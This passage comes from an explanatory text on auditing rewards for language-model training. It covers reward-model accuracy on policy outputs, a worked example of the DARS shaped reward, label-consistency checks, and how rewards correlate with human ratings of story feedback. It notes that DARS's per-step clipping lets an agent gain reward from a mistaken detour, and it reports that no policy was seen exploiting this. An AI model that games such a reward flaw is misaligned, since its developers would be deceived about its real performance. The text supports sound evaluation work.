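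The difficulty arises partly because benchmark answers come from language models other than the policy. Of the five reward models in the Pythia experiment, the one trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate on such answers (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). A developer can get a more relevant score by sampling answers from the policy, having trusted supervisors label some pairs, and measuring the accuracy and the variance. The developer has to repeat this as the policy changes.

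### Auditing a shaped reward for agents

When a shaped reward depends on labels, a developer can also check the labels directly. Chen and colleagues provide a good example, because they examined DARS's labels separately from the policies it trained. The reward works as follows:

1. A language model reads a finished attempt and lists the conditions the task requires. A shopping task might require the right product, size, scent and price.
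2. Fixed rules link conditions that depend on each other. Size and scent depend on the product, but price doesn't.
3. The language model marks the steps at which the agent met, broke or repaired each condition.
4. A program calculates a potential, which is the average credit over all conditions. A condition that has been met counts as 1, or less if something it depends on is broken. With the default setting, it counts as e^(−1), or 0.37, when the broken condition is one link away, and 0.14 when it is two links away.
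5. Each step earns the change in the potential.

Suppose the agent has met all four conditions for buying a lotion, so the potential is 1. It then switches to body wash by mistake. The product now counts as 0, size and scent count as 0.37 each, and price still counts as 1, so the potential falls to 0.43. The agent loses 0.57 and gets it back when it returns to the lotion.

By default, however, the program limits each step's reward to between −0.3 and 0.3. The mistake then lowers the total reward by only 0.3. If the agent repairs it in one step and confirms the right product in the next, it earns 0.3 and 0.25, so the detour adds 0.25 overall. Chen and colleagues point out this flaw and don't claim that DARS leaves the best policy unchanged. They saw no policy exploit the flaw, and steps with negative rewards were rare. But on the shopping task, the smaller model succeeded less often with the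 default version of DARS (63.0%) than with no shaping (65.9%), and most often with DARS without the limit (67.7%).

To measure how consistent the labels were, though not how accurate, the researchers had the same language model annotate 1,000 failed household attempts twice. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for conditions met, 0.68 for conditions broken and 0.59 for repairs, which were also the rarest event.

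Six reviewers compared 54 annotations with the full attempts to check their accuracy. They judged 63% correct and found minor errors in 22% and major errors in 15%. In a typical major error, the annotator credited the agent for seeing an object but not for picking it up later. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary attempts is probably lower.

The next check was whether the final potential separates successes from failures. In 128 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter policy, a randomly chosen success had a higher final potential than a randomly chosen failure about 93% of the time. But the annotator had been told whether each attempt succeeded, so it could have scored 100% by ignoring every step and marking all conditions as met in successes and none in failures. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a consistency check, not as proof that the labels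 for individual steps are right. Repeating the test with the outcome hidden from the annotator would give better evidence.

Another control kept the labels and changed only how the program used them. For mathematics problems solved without tools, one version of DARS rewarded individual steps, and the other turned the same labels into a single score for the whole answer. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.2% with step rewards and 56.9% with the single score. The model scored 57.5% before training and 57.7% when trained only on the task's own reward, so step rewards added about half a point to ordinary training. The gap between the two versions is larger, at 1.3 points, partly because training with the single score left the model 0.6 points below its untrained result.

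### Checking a reward against human ratings

Auditors can also check whether people agree with the reward. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to give writers feedback. The reward was the average of three reward models' scores for whether the feedback identified the story's biggest problem, whether it was specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. They trained these reward models on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated.

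The reward models' scores correlated with human labels at 0.54 for identifying the biggest problem, 0.87 for being specific and 0.65 for improving the story. A reward built from them could therefore favour specific feedback about a minor problem, because the scores track specificity much more reliably than importance.

The researchers then compared the reward with separate human ratings from their evaluation of the finished models. The reward's correlation with human ratings of overall constructiveness was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a group of AI judges. This supports their choice of reward models over AI judges, though the difference is small.

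A correlation of 0.43 means the reward accounts for about 18% of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest is disagreement among the raters, which no reward could predict. Comparing one group's ratings with another's would show how high the correlation could realistically be.

Stahl and colleagues report that both people and AI judges preferred their trained models' feedback, so a moderate correlation can be enough for a reward to be useful. This result doesn't show how long training can safely continue. To find that out, the developer would need to have people rate outputs from several points in training, without telling them which came later, and check whether their ratings keep rising with the reward.
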